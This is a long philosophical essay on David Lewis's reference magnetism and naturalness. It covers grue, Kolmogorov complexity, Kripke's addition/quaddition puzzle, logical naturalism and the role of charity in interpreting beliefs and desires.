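Lewis can reply that neither pair belongs in the base vocabulary, because neither green nor grue will be on physics' list of perfectly natural properties. The only known way to define grue in physical terms is to define green and blue first and then add the date, which is a good reason to expect grue to have the longer definition. But this reasoning depends on physics having the right list, so we can't use definition length to decide which properties belong on it. Definition length only extends the distinction between more and less natural properties to cats and colours, and that distinction must already hold among the properties of physics.

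Williams uses two characters to show what follows if someone rejects the list. Sensible Sandy measures the length of definitions in Lewis's canonical language. Crazy Cate measures it in a language whose basic predicates each stand for the scrambled counterpart of a perfectly natural property. By Cate's measure, the scrambled interpretation of English has the short definitions, while the ordinary interpretation's definitions must include a swap. Sandy and Cate agree about which English sentences are true in every possible situation, and disagree only about what the words refer to.

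Cate's theory is needlessly complicated only by Sandy's measure. Williams, following an argument of Hartry Field's, suggests that the choice between the two theories may be partly a matter of convention, like driving on the left. If psychology and the other sciences need only the truth conditions of whole sentences, either theory would serve them, and Sandy's relation just happens to be the one people call "reference". One theory may still be better, since some conventions are better than others. Williams mentions Sider's view that the best beliefs are true and also use concepts that match the structure of the world. If Sider is right, there is a reason to use Sandy's vocabulary that doesn't depend on counting symbols, though a philosopher who sees nothing wrong with true beliefs about grue things won't accept it.

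### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Computer scientists have a precise result about how much the choice of language can affect the length of a definition. We can describe a class of things by listing the things in a fixed order and writing 1 for each member and 0 for each non-member. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of the resulting string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. K(*x*) depends on the programming language, which must be *universal*, meaning that we can use it to write an interpreter for any other programming language. An interpreter is a program that runs programs written in another language.

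In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov proved what is now known as the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program for *x* in V gives a program in U that prints *x* and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so *c* can be the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

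This is very helpful for the messiest classes. A million things form 2^1,000,000 classes, but there are so few short programs that fewer than one class in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than a million bits. Changing to another language can shorten a class's shortest program by at most *c*, so unless *c* is enormous, nearly all of these classes remain very complex. That supports Lewis's claim that the countless miscellaneous classes are poor candidates in any reasonable vocabulary.

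But the deviant interpretations that philosophers discuss usually have quite short descriptions. "Cats born before 2100", for example, just adds a date to "cats". The theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of strings in the same order only if their complexities differ by more than 2*c*, because one complexity could rise by *c* while the other falls by *c*. In the colour example, the lengths of green and grue each change by seven symbols, in opposite directions. *c* would therefore have to be at least seven, so the theorem would guarantee the order only if the lengths differed by more than fourteen, and they differ by seven. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language often takes thousands of symbols, and *c* has no upper limit across all pairs of languages, because for any string one can design a universal language in which it has a one-bit program.

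Definition lengths may vary more than the theorem allows for programs. A program can define "green" once and then reuse the short name. A formula in the canonical language has no abbreviations, so a change of vocabulary lengthens it everywhere a replaced word occurs. If each old word has a definition of eight symbols in the new vocabulary, a long formula could become more than four times as long. Searching also cannot always find the shortest description, since no program can compute K(*x*) for every string. A search may find a shorter program than the best one known, but a failed search usually doesn't prove that the best known program is the shortest.

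### Whether logical words can be natural

The count also depends on which logical words the canonical language contains. If it had a single connective for "if this, then that, otherwise the other", grue would be "if E then G, otherwise B", which has four symbols instead of eight. With suitable twenty-five-place connectives, some very miscellaneous classes would have short definitions. Williams suggests that Lewis could allow only objectively privileged logical operations. There might be a universal of conjunction and one of negation, but none for a twenty-five-place connective.

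This may exclude the absurd cases, but logicians have several equally good sets of simple connectives. One set consists of "and" and "not", and another has only the *Sheffer stroke*, written p | q, which means that p and q are not both true. With "and" and "not", being green and examined takes three symbols, and not being both green and examined takes four. The stroke reverses the ranking again, because not being both green and examined takes three symbols, G | E, while being green and examined takes seven, (G | E) | (G | E).

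Sider, who credits the comparison to Phillip Bricker, says none of the usual sets of connectives seems the most natural. He says the same of relations such as "earlier than" and "later than", since each is definable from the other and it is hard to believe that only one is perfectly natural. Williams thinks the choice of connectives is simply conventional, and harmless where it doesn't affect the truth conditions of sentences. That seems fair when one property's definition is hundreds of symbols longer than its rivals' definitions. It seems less fair when two definitions differ by only a few symbols, because the convention could then decide which property a word refers to.

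"Something" and "everything" raise a harder problem. In later work, Sider asked what makes a person's "everything" mean everything, rather than some operation that gives the same results in every sentence uttered so far but bizarre results in new ones. He answered that the meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural. Sud calls this *logical naturalism* and defends it with an argument that holds even if use somehow fixes the meaning of every sentence.

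Sud starts by assuming that English cannot express every proposition. If we removed "knows" and all related words from English, the remaining language presumably couldn't express the proposition that a certain person knows that grass is green. Likewise, some richer language could probably express propositions that English can't. Let *q* be a proposition that no English formula expresses, and consider the property that everything has if *q* is true and nothing has if *q* is false. No English predicate expresses this property either, because if one did, combining it with a variable would give a formula that expresses *q*.

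Ordinarily, "something" combines with a property to give the proposition that something has it. Sud's deviant "something" does the same for every property except the inexpressible one, for which it gives the proposition that monkeys fly. English speakers have no predicate for that property, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions. Every name and predicate also keeps its referent, so the two interpretations tie if the score counts only the lengths assigned to names and predicates.

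We could break the tie by counting the logical words too. The deviant "something" takes longer to define, because its definition has to state the exception. But this is true only if the canonical language already contains the ordinary "something". If its basic word were the deviant one, the ordinary meaning might have the longer definition, as green does when we start from grue. Sud therefore concludes that the ordinary meaning must be objectively more natural. Williams gives a different reason for using an unrestricted quantifier, which is that people need to be able to want there to be no suffering at all, not just none in a certain region. That is a good reason not to restrict "everything" to a region, but it doesn't apply to Sud's deviant "something", which doesn't change the content of any sentence.

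Some philosophers will reply that the meaning of "something" consists only in the inferences it allows, and those haven't changed. Sud answers with another construction that also changes a predicate. It takes a word that could not apply to anything, such as "non-self-identical", and assigns it a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world has. It then alters the logical words so that the sentences keep their meanings. The new referent is as natural as a referent can be, so without logical naturalism the theory can't settle what the predicate refers to. Some philosophers reject the construction's assumptions about merely possible kinds of thing, but Sud replies that it would be strange if determinate reference depended on them.

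### Properties without a finite definition

So far we have assumed that every property has a finite definition. Sider thinks blue and green presumably have no finite definition in terms of physics, even though the physical facts determine which things are green. There may be infinitely many physical ways to be green, and a complete definition would have to list them all. The definitions of green and grue would then both be infinitely long. Any interpretation that assigned such a property to even one word would have an infinite score, so the equation couldn't rank these interpretations against each other.

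Sider himself considers more than the number of symbols in a definition. A property is closer to the perfectly natural ones if it has a finite definition than if it has only an infinite one. A disjunctive definition ("either this or that") also puts a property further away than a non-disjunctive one of equal length. On this account, grue is less natural than green because it is more disjunctive. This gives the right order, but Sider doesn't try to say how much a disjunction reduces naturalness compared with extra length. Without that, the account gives no numbers to add up, and the problem of the three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human" returns.

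There might also be no perfectly natural properties to start from. Sider describes a possible world called Onion, where every physical property consists in an arrangement of parts with more basic properties, and so on forever. To have one such property is to consist of two parts a certain distance apart, each with its own more basic property. To have one of those is to consist of two smaller parts a quarter of that distance apart. One can always lengthen a definition by going down another level, so no property has a definition of final length. Sider suggests comparing two properties in Onion by their distance from all the properties that are more natural than both. This may order them correctly, but, as he says, it uses the notion of relative naturalness that it was meant to explain. He adds that, for all anyone knows, the actual world could be like Onion.

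### Doing without perfectly natural properties

One way to avoid these problems is to measure the length of definitions in a more familiar language, such as English, instead of the canonical language. Williams calls this *parochial eligibility*. It still balances fit against length, but cats and shoes now have one-word definitions, so we don't have to define them in terms of quarks.

English would make a bad base vocabulary. Suppose another community uses a colour word "G" much as English speakers use "green", except that "G" includes some bluer shades and leaves out some yellowish ones. The obvious interpretation is that "G" refers to a slightly different colour. But that colour takes a long description in English, while "green" is one word, so the measure favours green even though green fits the community's use less well. English also contains the words "refers" and "means", so the account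 would use reference to explain reference. And English may have no way to describe what people talk about in a world made of completely different stuff, whereas Lewis's measure would start from whatever was perfectly natural there.

Williams therefore proposes revising English before using it. He would remove words about meaning and thought and words that rest on confusions. Where a word draws an arbitrary boundary, he would add words for all the similar properties, so that the colour of "G" would be as easy to define as green. Another version uses the vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology, which avoids some of the bias of English but brings back the problem of defining shoes.

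In both versions the base vocabulary is a list, and nothing objective unites the properties on it. Williams accepts this. He thinks that if the theory gives plausible results about what people's words refer to, it is no objection that someone could have started from French or Swahili and got a slightly different list. Such a list can still rule out the scrambled interpretations of "purrs" if purring is easier to define from it than the scrambled property. But Cate also has a list, and on the parochial view Sandy can no longer say that the other list is objectively better.

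## Addition, quaddition and how a rule goes on

Ana has done sums since she was small, but she has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5 if she means by "+" what she has always meant.

Kripke introduced this sceptic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which sets out a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but suggests that Ana has never used "+" for addition. Perhaps she has used it for *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers are right either way. Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Ana should make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses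 that the puzzle isn't about bad memory, since the sceptic lets Ana recall everything she has ever done and thought. The sceptic asks which part of it makes it true that she meant addition.

She might mention the instructions she learned for adding *x* and *y*, which were to count out *x* marbles, count out *y* more, push the heaps together and count them all. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely often. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is to count in the usual way, except that a heap made from two heaps gets the answer 5 if either of them had 57 or more marbles. If she explains "count" with another instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too.

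Ana's dispositions look more promising, because she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. However, the sceptic can move the bound from 57 to a number so large that Ana would die before she finished reading it. She has no disposition to answer questions about such numbers, so her dispositions fit both addition and quaddition. Nobody knows what she would say if she had a much bigger brain and a much longer life, and she might go mad. If we add that she must still be carrying out her intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if meaning were just disposition, 28 would be the correct answer given what that person means by "+".

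Simon Blackburn replied to the problem of large numbers by arguing that a glass is disposed to shatter even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answered that we can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ana might need a brain the size of the universe to do the largest sums. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that she has the potential to be world champion.

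### "Worse by a disjunction"

Lewis agrees that dispositions aren't enough, since someone who faced a hard enough sum might put the homework aside. He defends an answer that most people would give before reading any philosophy. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, and to quadd is to do something different. Nothing in Ana constitutes an intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. The sceptic will ask why adding counts as going on in the same way, since a quadder could say that quadding does. Lewis answers that the instances of adding are objectively alike in a way that the instances of quadding are not. Adding is far less natural than having unit charge, and quadding isn't completely unnatural, but quadding is less natural than adding because it "is worse by a disjunction".

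We can find the disjunction by writing out both functions. Let S(*y*) be the number after *y*. Two lines define addition:

- *x* + 0 = *x*
- *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

The second line reduces a sum to a smaller one, so that 68 + 57 is the number after 68 + 56, and so on down to 68 + 0. These definitions are *recursive*, which means that they define a function's value for one number using its value for a smaller one. For quaddition, written ⊕, we need a third line:

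- *x* ⊕ *y* = 5 if 57 ≤ *x* or 57 ≤ *y*
- *x* ⊕ 0 = *x*
- *x* ⊕ S(*y*) = S(*x* ⊕ *y*)

The rule is to use the first line that applies. The last two lines are the same as for addition, and the new line contains the word "or".

Not counting brackets, the definition of addition has 14 signs. The definition of quaddition adds a line of 25 signs, for a total of 39, if we write the numbers in binary, where 5 is 101 and 57 is 111001. Twelve of the 25 signs are the digits of the bound, 57, which appears twice. The two definitions use thirteen different signs between them, including brackets, so four bits are enough to encode each sign, and quaddition takes 100 more bits than addition.

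If an observer's prior probability for each function halves with every extra bit in its definition, the observer will favour addition by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. Ana's past answers don't change these odds, because both functions predict them equally well. Moving the bound to a larger number usually adds digits and increases the odds, but not always. A googol has 333 binary digits, yet anyone who has already defined powers can write it as 10¹⁰⁰. Specifying any such bound still takes extra bits, which the definition of addition doesn't need. But the calculation depends on starting from S and ≤, and someone who started from bent versions of these could get the opposite result.

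The odds illustrate Lewis's answer, but they misleadingly suggest that there is already a fact about which function Ana means, and that simplicity is evidence about it. Kripke considered and rejected an appeal to simplicity, and the sceptic's complaint is that there is no such fact to have evidence about. Lewis treats naturalness as part of what determines Ana's meaning, not as evidence about it. In his view, to have a certain intention just *is* to be in states to which the best interpretation assigns that intention, and the naturalness of what it assigns is part of what makes an interpretation best. The odds are therefore not a one in 10³⁰ chance that Ana has secretly been quadding all along.

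### Going out of one's way to quadd

Lewis allows that someone could intend to quadd. Ana might decide to tease the philosophers, tell herself explicitly that from now on she will quadd, and then do it. An interpretation on which she still intends to add would now fit badly with what she says and does. She has to go out of her way to intend to quadd, but to intend to add she needs only states that would fit either interpretation, because "addition can win by default".

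Suppose Ana says nothing about her plan but answers 5 to 68 + 57. If someone who is adding would make that slip once in a million times, and someone who is quadding would almost always say 5, her answer reduces the observer's odds on addition from about 10³⁰ to about 10²⁴. Five such answers would make the odds about even, if the slips are independent. This works for a bound of 57, but if the bound were beyond anyone's reach, no answer Ana could give would favour quaddition, and she would have to state the rule.

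Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, finds this last result hard to accept. Suppose that everyone whose dispositions agree with addition for all the numbers they can handle means addition. Someone who meant quaddition with an unreachable bound would have the same dispositions, so they would also count as meaning addition. A person could mean quaddition only by giving answers that are wrong for quaddition, which is absurd. So no human being could mean quaddition by a basic symbol, one that they hadn't defined in other words. Boghossian asks what makes plus so special that everyone ends up meaning it.

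Lewis could accept the conclusion, because the person in his example who intends to quadd has defined quaddition. It seems right that people must do something odd to mean something odd, and that they may have to do it in words. Lewis also has an answer to what makes plus special, provided that functions can be natural.

### Sentences too long for anyone to say

The same problem affects nearly every sentence of English. Hardly anyone writes a sentence of more than a hundred words, but the rules of English allow infinitely many longer ones, and these have meanings too. Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, asks where their meanings come from if nobody ever uses them.

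Lewis had earlier proposed that a community uses a language when its members have a convention of being truthful and trusting in it. They try to say only what is true in that language, and expect the same of others. Stephen Schiffer objected that this doesn't determine the meanings of sentences that nobody utters, since nobody utters them falsely in any language. Two languages could give the same meaning to every sentence that people use and very different meanings to the rest, and the community would be truthful and trusting in both.

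Lewis first replied that people may think a million-word sentence, however unlikely, would be more likely to be uttered if it were true than if it were false. By 1992 he had given up this reply. Someone who heard such a sentence, with clauses inside clauses and references to "the aforementioned", would suppose that the speaker was filibustering, trying to win a bet or raving, so its truth would make almost no difference to the chance of hearing it.

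Lewis's new answer is extrapolation. Use gives meanings to the sentences people use, those meanings determine the rules of the language, and the rules give meanings to the other sentences. Lewis says he had avoided this obvious solution because of Kripke's puzzle, since many sets of rules agree about the used sentences. One of them adds to English the rule that any expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" is a sentence meaning that God is great. He calls grammars like this *bent*, and the kind a linguist would propose *straight*. To extrapolate is to go on by the same straight rules. More than one straight grammar may fit, but the used part of English is large and varied, and he thinks we can reasonably hope that they all agree about the rest.

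He also gives a warning that applies to counting signs. If we need the difference between straight and bent to explain what words mean, it would be circular to define a straight rule as one with a short statement in our language. The 14 signs for addition therefore show that it is straight only if the signs stand for things that are already natural, so Lewis couldn't accept a list of basic words just because English speakers find it convenient.

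### Whether a function can be natural

Lewis can take a list of natural properties from physics, but it isn't obvious that he can get natural functions there too. Boghossian considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to define "natural" as whatever makes plus the right answer to Kripke's puzzle. He compares this to a philosopher who can't explain how knowledge differs from a justified belief that is true only by luck, and who simply names the difference "q". The second, which he thinks is unlikely to work, is to take a notion of naturalness from somewhere else, such as the theory of similarity or of laws, and show that it also ranks plus above quus.

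That seems too pessimistic about addition. Physicists use addition when they say that the charge of a system is the sum of the charges of its parts. A version of this law with quaddition and some enormous bound could fit every observation, but it would be needlessly complicated. So a notion of naturalness taken from the theory of laws extends to at least one function. It won't help with functions that no law needs, such as the one that gives the *n*th prime number.

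Logic gives another reason. If there are exactly two cats and exactly three dogs, and nothing is both, then there are exactly five things that are cats or dogs. We can state this without numbers, using only the logical words "something", "not", "and", "or" and "is the same thing as", and it is a truth of logic. There is a similar truth for 68, 57 and 125, though it would fill pages, and the corresponding sentence for 68, 57 and 5 is false whenever there are that many cats and dogs. If logical words can have more or less natural meanings, as Sider and Sud think, then addition is the function that goes with the natural meanings of "something" and "or". A sceptic who reinterprets "count" as "quount" would have to reinterpret these words too. This answer requires Lewis to assume more than he did in 1983, since he would need natural meanings for logical words as well as natural properties, but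 it doesn't define "natural" as whatever solves the puzzle.

### Machines that run out of digits

A finite machine makes it harder to dismiss the rivals to addition. An electronic adder that stores every number in eight binary digits can handle only the numbers from 0 to 255. When it adds 200 and 100, it has no room for the ninth digit and gives 44, which is 300 minus 256. Of the 65,536 pairs of numbers it accepts, it gives the true sum for 32,896 and a number 256 too small for the other 32,640. The function "add, then drop the ninth digit" fits all of its answers, whereas addition fits about half.

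If we interpret the adder as Lewis interprets people, the truncated function will probably be the correct interpretation. Its definition is only a little longer than that of addition, whereas interpreting the machine as adding means attributing 32,640 errors to it. This result is acceptable, because programmers sometimes describe such a circuit as doing arithmetic in which 0 comes after 255. If the machine instead displayed "error" when the sum was too large, it would give no wrong sums. Addition would then fit every number it displayed, but so would every function that agrees with addition for sums up to 255, and we would choose addition because it is the most natural of them. Ana is more like this second machine, since she gives up on very large numbers and doesn't produce wrong answers by a rule.

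*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that no physical thing can follow a mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone. The argument develops Edward Stabler's case of a simple device, but the difficulty is supposed to affect every finite mechanism. What counts as the device working normally depends on which rule it is meant to follow, so it doesn't help to say that it would go on adding if it worked normally. Lewis could accept nearly all of this. He says the missing constraint concerns the content and not the thinker, so he doesn't expect to find it by examining the machine more closely.

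But Lewis isn't clear about a machine, or a brain, that contains something bent. Suppose Ana's brain has a part that no sum has yet activated, and that would make her answer 5 whenever a number reached a million. In 1983 Lewis included in the evidence what people's states would cause in other circumstances, and said that Ana intends to add because nothing in her constitutes an intention to do different things. The hidden part seems to be evidence against this. In 1992 he considered a bent grammar written in the brain and said that straight extrapolation would still give the right meanings. Otherwise, we would be making a risky guess about the hidden workings of the brain whenever we worked out what a long sentence means. Perhaps he can hold both views, because a language belongs to a community and an intention belongs to one person. It would still be odd if "+" meant addition in Ana's language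 while she unknowingly intended something else by it.

### Why Ana should answer 125

Kripke required that the fact that selects the right function also show that Ana is justified in answering 125. In his view, if she means addition by "+", then 125 is the answer she ought to give, not merely the one she is likely to give. Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's appeal to natural properties fails here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her objection, naturalness might determine which answers are correct, but it can't show that a speaker is justified in giving them.

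Part of the demand is easy to meet. If Ana means addition, 125 is the correct answer, and she should say so if she wants to answer correctly. Boghossian doubts that meaning involves any stronger "ought" than this. The harder part concerns Ana's own point of view. She knows at once what she means by "+", and she doesn't infer it from a theory of natural functions that she has never heard of. It would be strange if her justification were a fact she couldn't cite.

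A defender of Lewis can distinguish what gives her thoughts their content from her reasons for her answer. Her reason for saying 125 is that 68 and 57 make 125, which she can check by carrying the one. Naturalness helps explain why that thought is about addition, but she doesn't need to consult it, just as she doesn't need to consult the history of English to use the word "seven". She can explain her authority about her own meaning similarly. When she thinks "by '+' I mean addition", the word "addition" gets its content in the same way as "+" does, so she is right without having to investigate. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, connects naturalness more closely with "ought" by arguing that, for Lewis, it affects meaning only through what it is reasonable to think.

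This won't satisfy someone who wants the fact about meaning to guide Ana in what to say next, but it's doubtful that anything could. Whatever she consulted would be like the instruction about marbles, which she could follow only if its words already meant something definite. The demand therefore counts against every answer to the sceptic that identifies a fact, not just the one that appeals to naturalness.

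In a 2017 book, Azzouni concludes that no such answer works, including reference magnetism in the versions of Lewis and Williams. He offers what Kripke called a *sceptical solution*, which gives up the facts the sceptic asks for and explains how people can get on without them. He describes private languages based on "disposition-meaning". A group could use them to communicate even though each speaker's language is strictly their own, and a Robinson Crusoe could use one alone on an island. Azzouni argues that refined versions of these languages have the same properties as ordinary human languages.

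If Azzouni is right, Lewis loses his main reason for believing in the constraint, which was that words plainly have fairly determinate meanings and something must account for this. But people have no dispositions to use "+" one way rather than another for numbers too large for anyone to think about. Most people believe that "+" has a right answer for those numbers too, and Azzouni has to account for that belief or explain it away.

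## Natural content for beliefs and desires

Ana presumably means addition by "+" because of what she and other people intend and expect when they use the sign. If intentions and beliefs already have definite contents, they might settle what words mean, and Putnam's argument about language would be much weaker. In the last pages of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis sets language aside and asks what makes someone's brain state a belief that it is raining or a desire for soup.

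He starts from the causes and effects of people's inner states. Round things in front of the eyes typically cause one state, another state typically causes a hand to go up, and many states cause one another. An interpretation assigns contents to these states, and it should fit what they do. If it describes a state as an intention to raise one's hand, that state should typically make the hand go up. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) compares contents to the numbers people use for temperatures. The numbers are useful because the relations between them match the relations between temperatures, even though there is no number 20 inside a warm room. Contents likewise help people keep track of what causes what in someone's head.

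Lewis argues that "preposterous and perverse" interpretations can fit just as well as sensible ones. An interpreter can get someone's beliefs badly wrong and make up for it by getting their desires wrong too.

### Fit in a simple model

To show this, Lewis describes a person's mind with two functions. The first, C, is a probability distribution over possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for everything to be. It represents how likely the person finds each world before getting any evidence. The second, V, gives each world a number for how desirable the person finds it. For simplicity, we assume there are finitely many worlds.

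Evidence E rules out some worlds, and the person divides all the probability among the rest in the same proportions as before. For any world *w* that E leaves open,

C(*w* | E) = C(*w*) / C(E)

The value of a behaviour B after evidence E is the average of V over the worlds in which B and E both hold, weighted by probability:

value(B, E) = [sum of C(*w*) × V(*w*) over those worlds] / C(B and E)

C and V *rationalise* behaviour B after a stream of evidence E if no alternative behaviour has a higher value. They *fit* the person if every stream of evidence E that the person might receive would produce a state that causes behaviour C and V rationalise after E.

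The definition covers evidence that the person never gets. Elliott gives the example of Karl, who may be afraid of clowns although no circus ever comes to town, because the sight of a red nose and silly shoes would make him run. Elliott also stresses that, for Lewis, a state's content depends on what it typically does in people generally, not only in the person who has it. This may help with the hidden part of Ana's brain that would make her answer 5 whenever a number reached a million. If other people are in the same state when they do sums but have no such part, what they would do counts too, and Ana can intend to add even though she would get those sums wrong.

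### Swapping worlds

Suppose Ana sends money to a hospital in a country she will never visit, and later gets a letter of thanks. In the kind world, the hospital uses the money to treat its patients. In the nasty world, the staff poison the patients and forge the letter. Ana sees and does the same things in both. These are the only two worlds in which she sends the money, and if she sends it, she gives the kind world a probability of 0.9 and the nasty one 0.1. She values the kind world at 10, the nasty one at 0, and keeping the money at 4.

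A perverse interpreter exchanges the two worlds' pairs of numbers:

| | Sensible C | Sensible V | C × V | Perverse C | Perverse V | C × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind world | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasty world | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Value of sending the money | | | 9 | | | 9 |

Sending the money still has a value of 9, which is more than 4, so both interpretations rationalise what Ana does. But on the second interpretation, she is fairly sure that the hospital will poison its patients, and she wants it to. The interpreter has to exchange the utilities as well as the probabilities. If the interpreter exchanged only the probabilities, sending the money would have a value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and Ana should have kept it.

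To prove this for any number of worlds, call two worlds *equivalent* if the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both, and sort all the worlds into classes of equivalent ones. A statement about the person's evidence or behaviour is true in every world of a class or in none of them. The worlds in which B and E both hold therefore make up a number of whole classes. For each such class K, let C(K) be its total probability and V(K) the average of V within it, weighted by C. Then

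value(B, E) = [sum of C(K) × V(K)] / [sum of C(K)]

where both sums run over the classes in which B and E hold. The formula no longer mentions individual worlds. If we exchange the pairs of two worlds in the same class, we only change the order in which we add up the numbers for that class, so C(K) and V(K) stay the same. Every behaviour then keeps its value after every stream of evidence, and a pair that fitted the person before will still fit.

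There are other ways to exploit this besides exchanging pairs. If V were 9 in both of the hospital's worlds, the average would again be 9, and Ana would seem not to care what happens to the patients. If a person values two worlds equally, exchanging them changes only the beliefs we attribute to her. Weatherson applies the argument to Goodman's puzzle by exchanging each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where they are all grue. If Ana doesn't care about the colour of emeralds that nobody will ever see, then on the new interpretation her desires are the same but she believes that all emeralds are grue.

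However, the swap can't change what Ana expects to see for herself. If she were going to visit the hospital, her evidence would differ between the kind world and the nasty one, so the two worlds would belong to different classes. Beliefs are therefore more constrained than Putnam's words, all of which one can reinterpret at once. Williams (2016), in *Representational scepticism*, calls the remaining difficulty the "bubble puzzle". People perceive and act on only a small region around them, and an interpretation can be sensible inside this bubble and perverse everywhere else. Most of what people have opinions about lies outside the bubble, including the far side of the Moon, the last dinosaurs and what their friends are doing in other rooms, so a great deal of indeterminacy remains.

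Lewis calls the simplifications in this model "dire". It leaves out details such as intentions, changes in a person's basic values and the limits of people's logical ability. He conjectures, without proving it, that a more realistic model would have the same problem. This seems plausible, because most of the missing details concern how states cause one another and cause behaviour, and a perverse interpretation can presumably respect those too.

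### Charity and eligible content

Lewis had already proposed another constraint in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which imagines someone who knows every physical fact about Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. One principle for doing so is *charity*, which requires that Karl have the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. These may differ from the interpreter's own. Some common method of learning from evidence should lead roughly from the interpreter's evidence to the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to Karl's. Likewise, some common set of basic values should account for the desires of both, given what each believes. If people have deceived Karl all his life, a charitable interpreter will attribute the resulting mistakes to him, and if his upbringing taught him to like raw eel, the interpreter will attribute that desire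 too. Lewis argues that interpreters should rely on their own opinion about what is reasonable, since the alternative is to rely on one they don't hold.

The principle of charity easily rules out the deviant interpretation in the hospital example. Nothing in Ana's life has given her a reason to expect poisoners, and wanting strangers poisoned for its own sake isn't a reasonable basic desire.

By 1983 Lewis thought that charity also needs natural properties. He took the content of a belief or desire to be a property that people believe or want themselves to have, such as living for a long time. A charitable interpreter will say that people want long life, not that they want long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case life for an even number of weeks.

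Fit can't exclude the second desire. Suppose Ana was born on a Tuesday and knows it. Both desires then give her the same reasons to look before she crosses the road. If she found a birth certificate with Monday as her day of birth, only the odd desire would give her a reason to start counting weeks. But an interpreter can preserve the odd desire by also attributing to her the odd belief that she was born on a Tuesday regardless of what any document shows. Two worlds with the same documents and different birthdays can be equivalent, so the combination fits everything Ana would do. Lewis excludes it because the property she supposedly wants is severely unnatural. For the same reason, he thinks charity includes a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue.

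In the case of the hospital, though, naturalness seems to make no difference, since being poisoned is about as natural as being cured. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, makes the same point about Lewis's favourite example of an unintelligible desire, a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. Naturalness would matter more if the desire were for mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody observes it. But Schwarz doubts that the constraint is necessary even here, because this desire is still more unusual than a desire for mud, and the other requirements of charity may already rule it out. One could replace Lewis's general principle with particular ones, such as that people have no basic desire for mud and don't believe that soup turns into kangaroos. Schwarz adds that the ordinary understanding of people probably doesn't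 treat physics as decisive about what they think.

The list of particular principles would have to be very long, because every ordinary desire has countless variants like the one about Mondays. Nobody has considered most of these variants, yet people recognise a new one as absurd as soon as they hear it, so they are probably relying on something more general than a list. But that might just be a reluctance to attribute pointless exceptions to one another, which wouldn't require a ranking of properties that starts from physics.

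Elliott also thinks that commentators have overstated the importance of naturalness. Lewis came to distinguish limits on what people can want for its own sake, limits on which hypotheses they find plausible before they have evidence, and limits on what can be a content at all. Naturalness matters mainly to the last of these. On Elliott's reading, fit takes priority, and the other principles mostly serve to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Naturalness therefore has a smaller role here than in the theory of language, where it had to outweigh some accepted sentences so that a whole community could be wrong about dogs. The theory of thought needs no special treatment of mistakes, since a reasonable person with misleading evidence will have false beliefs.

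### Whether Lewis believed the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*

If charity helps determine the contents of people's thoughts, and their words get their meanings from those thoughts, it isn't clear why words need a naturalness constraint of their own. Yet in *Putnam's Paradox* Lewis defended one as an addition to global descriptivism. Schwarz calls the combined theory *magnetised global descriptivism* and thinks Lewis never held it.

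One reason is that it looks like a bad theory by Lewis's own standards. Schwarz imagines a community whose whole language consists of "It's raining", "It's snowing" and "The sun is shining". People could easily use these sentences to tell one another about the weather. But their total theory at any time might consist of one sentence, and countless interpretations would make it true. The theory also allows words to have secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a far more natural class on their own, so "poiu" might apply only to them without anyone knowing it. Lewis could reply, as he did about "grue", that an explicit definition can outweigh low eligibility, but then he has to rely on his vague trade-off to give the right result.

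Schwarz also notes that in other work, both before and after 1984, Lewis traced the meanings of sentences to conventions of truthfulness and trust, which consist of people's beliefs, desires and expectations about one another. Schwarz therefore reads *Putnam's Paradox* as an answer on Putnam's terms, which Lewis was happy to give because he believed a similar problem about thought had a similar solution.

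Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, citing Lewis's letters. In 1988 Lewis wrote, describing his own view, that once naturalness had excluded the "over gruesome" interpretations, he hoped that fit, something like making ideal theory true, could settle the interpretation. In 2001 he wrote that fairly determinate content, in thought or language, "requires reference magnetism". Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also deny that reference magnetism conflicts with Lewis's account of conventions. That account settles only the truth conditions of whole sentences, which leave open whether "Felix" refers to the cat or the Moon, and naturalness could then decide between them.

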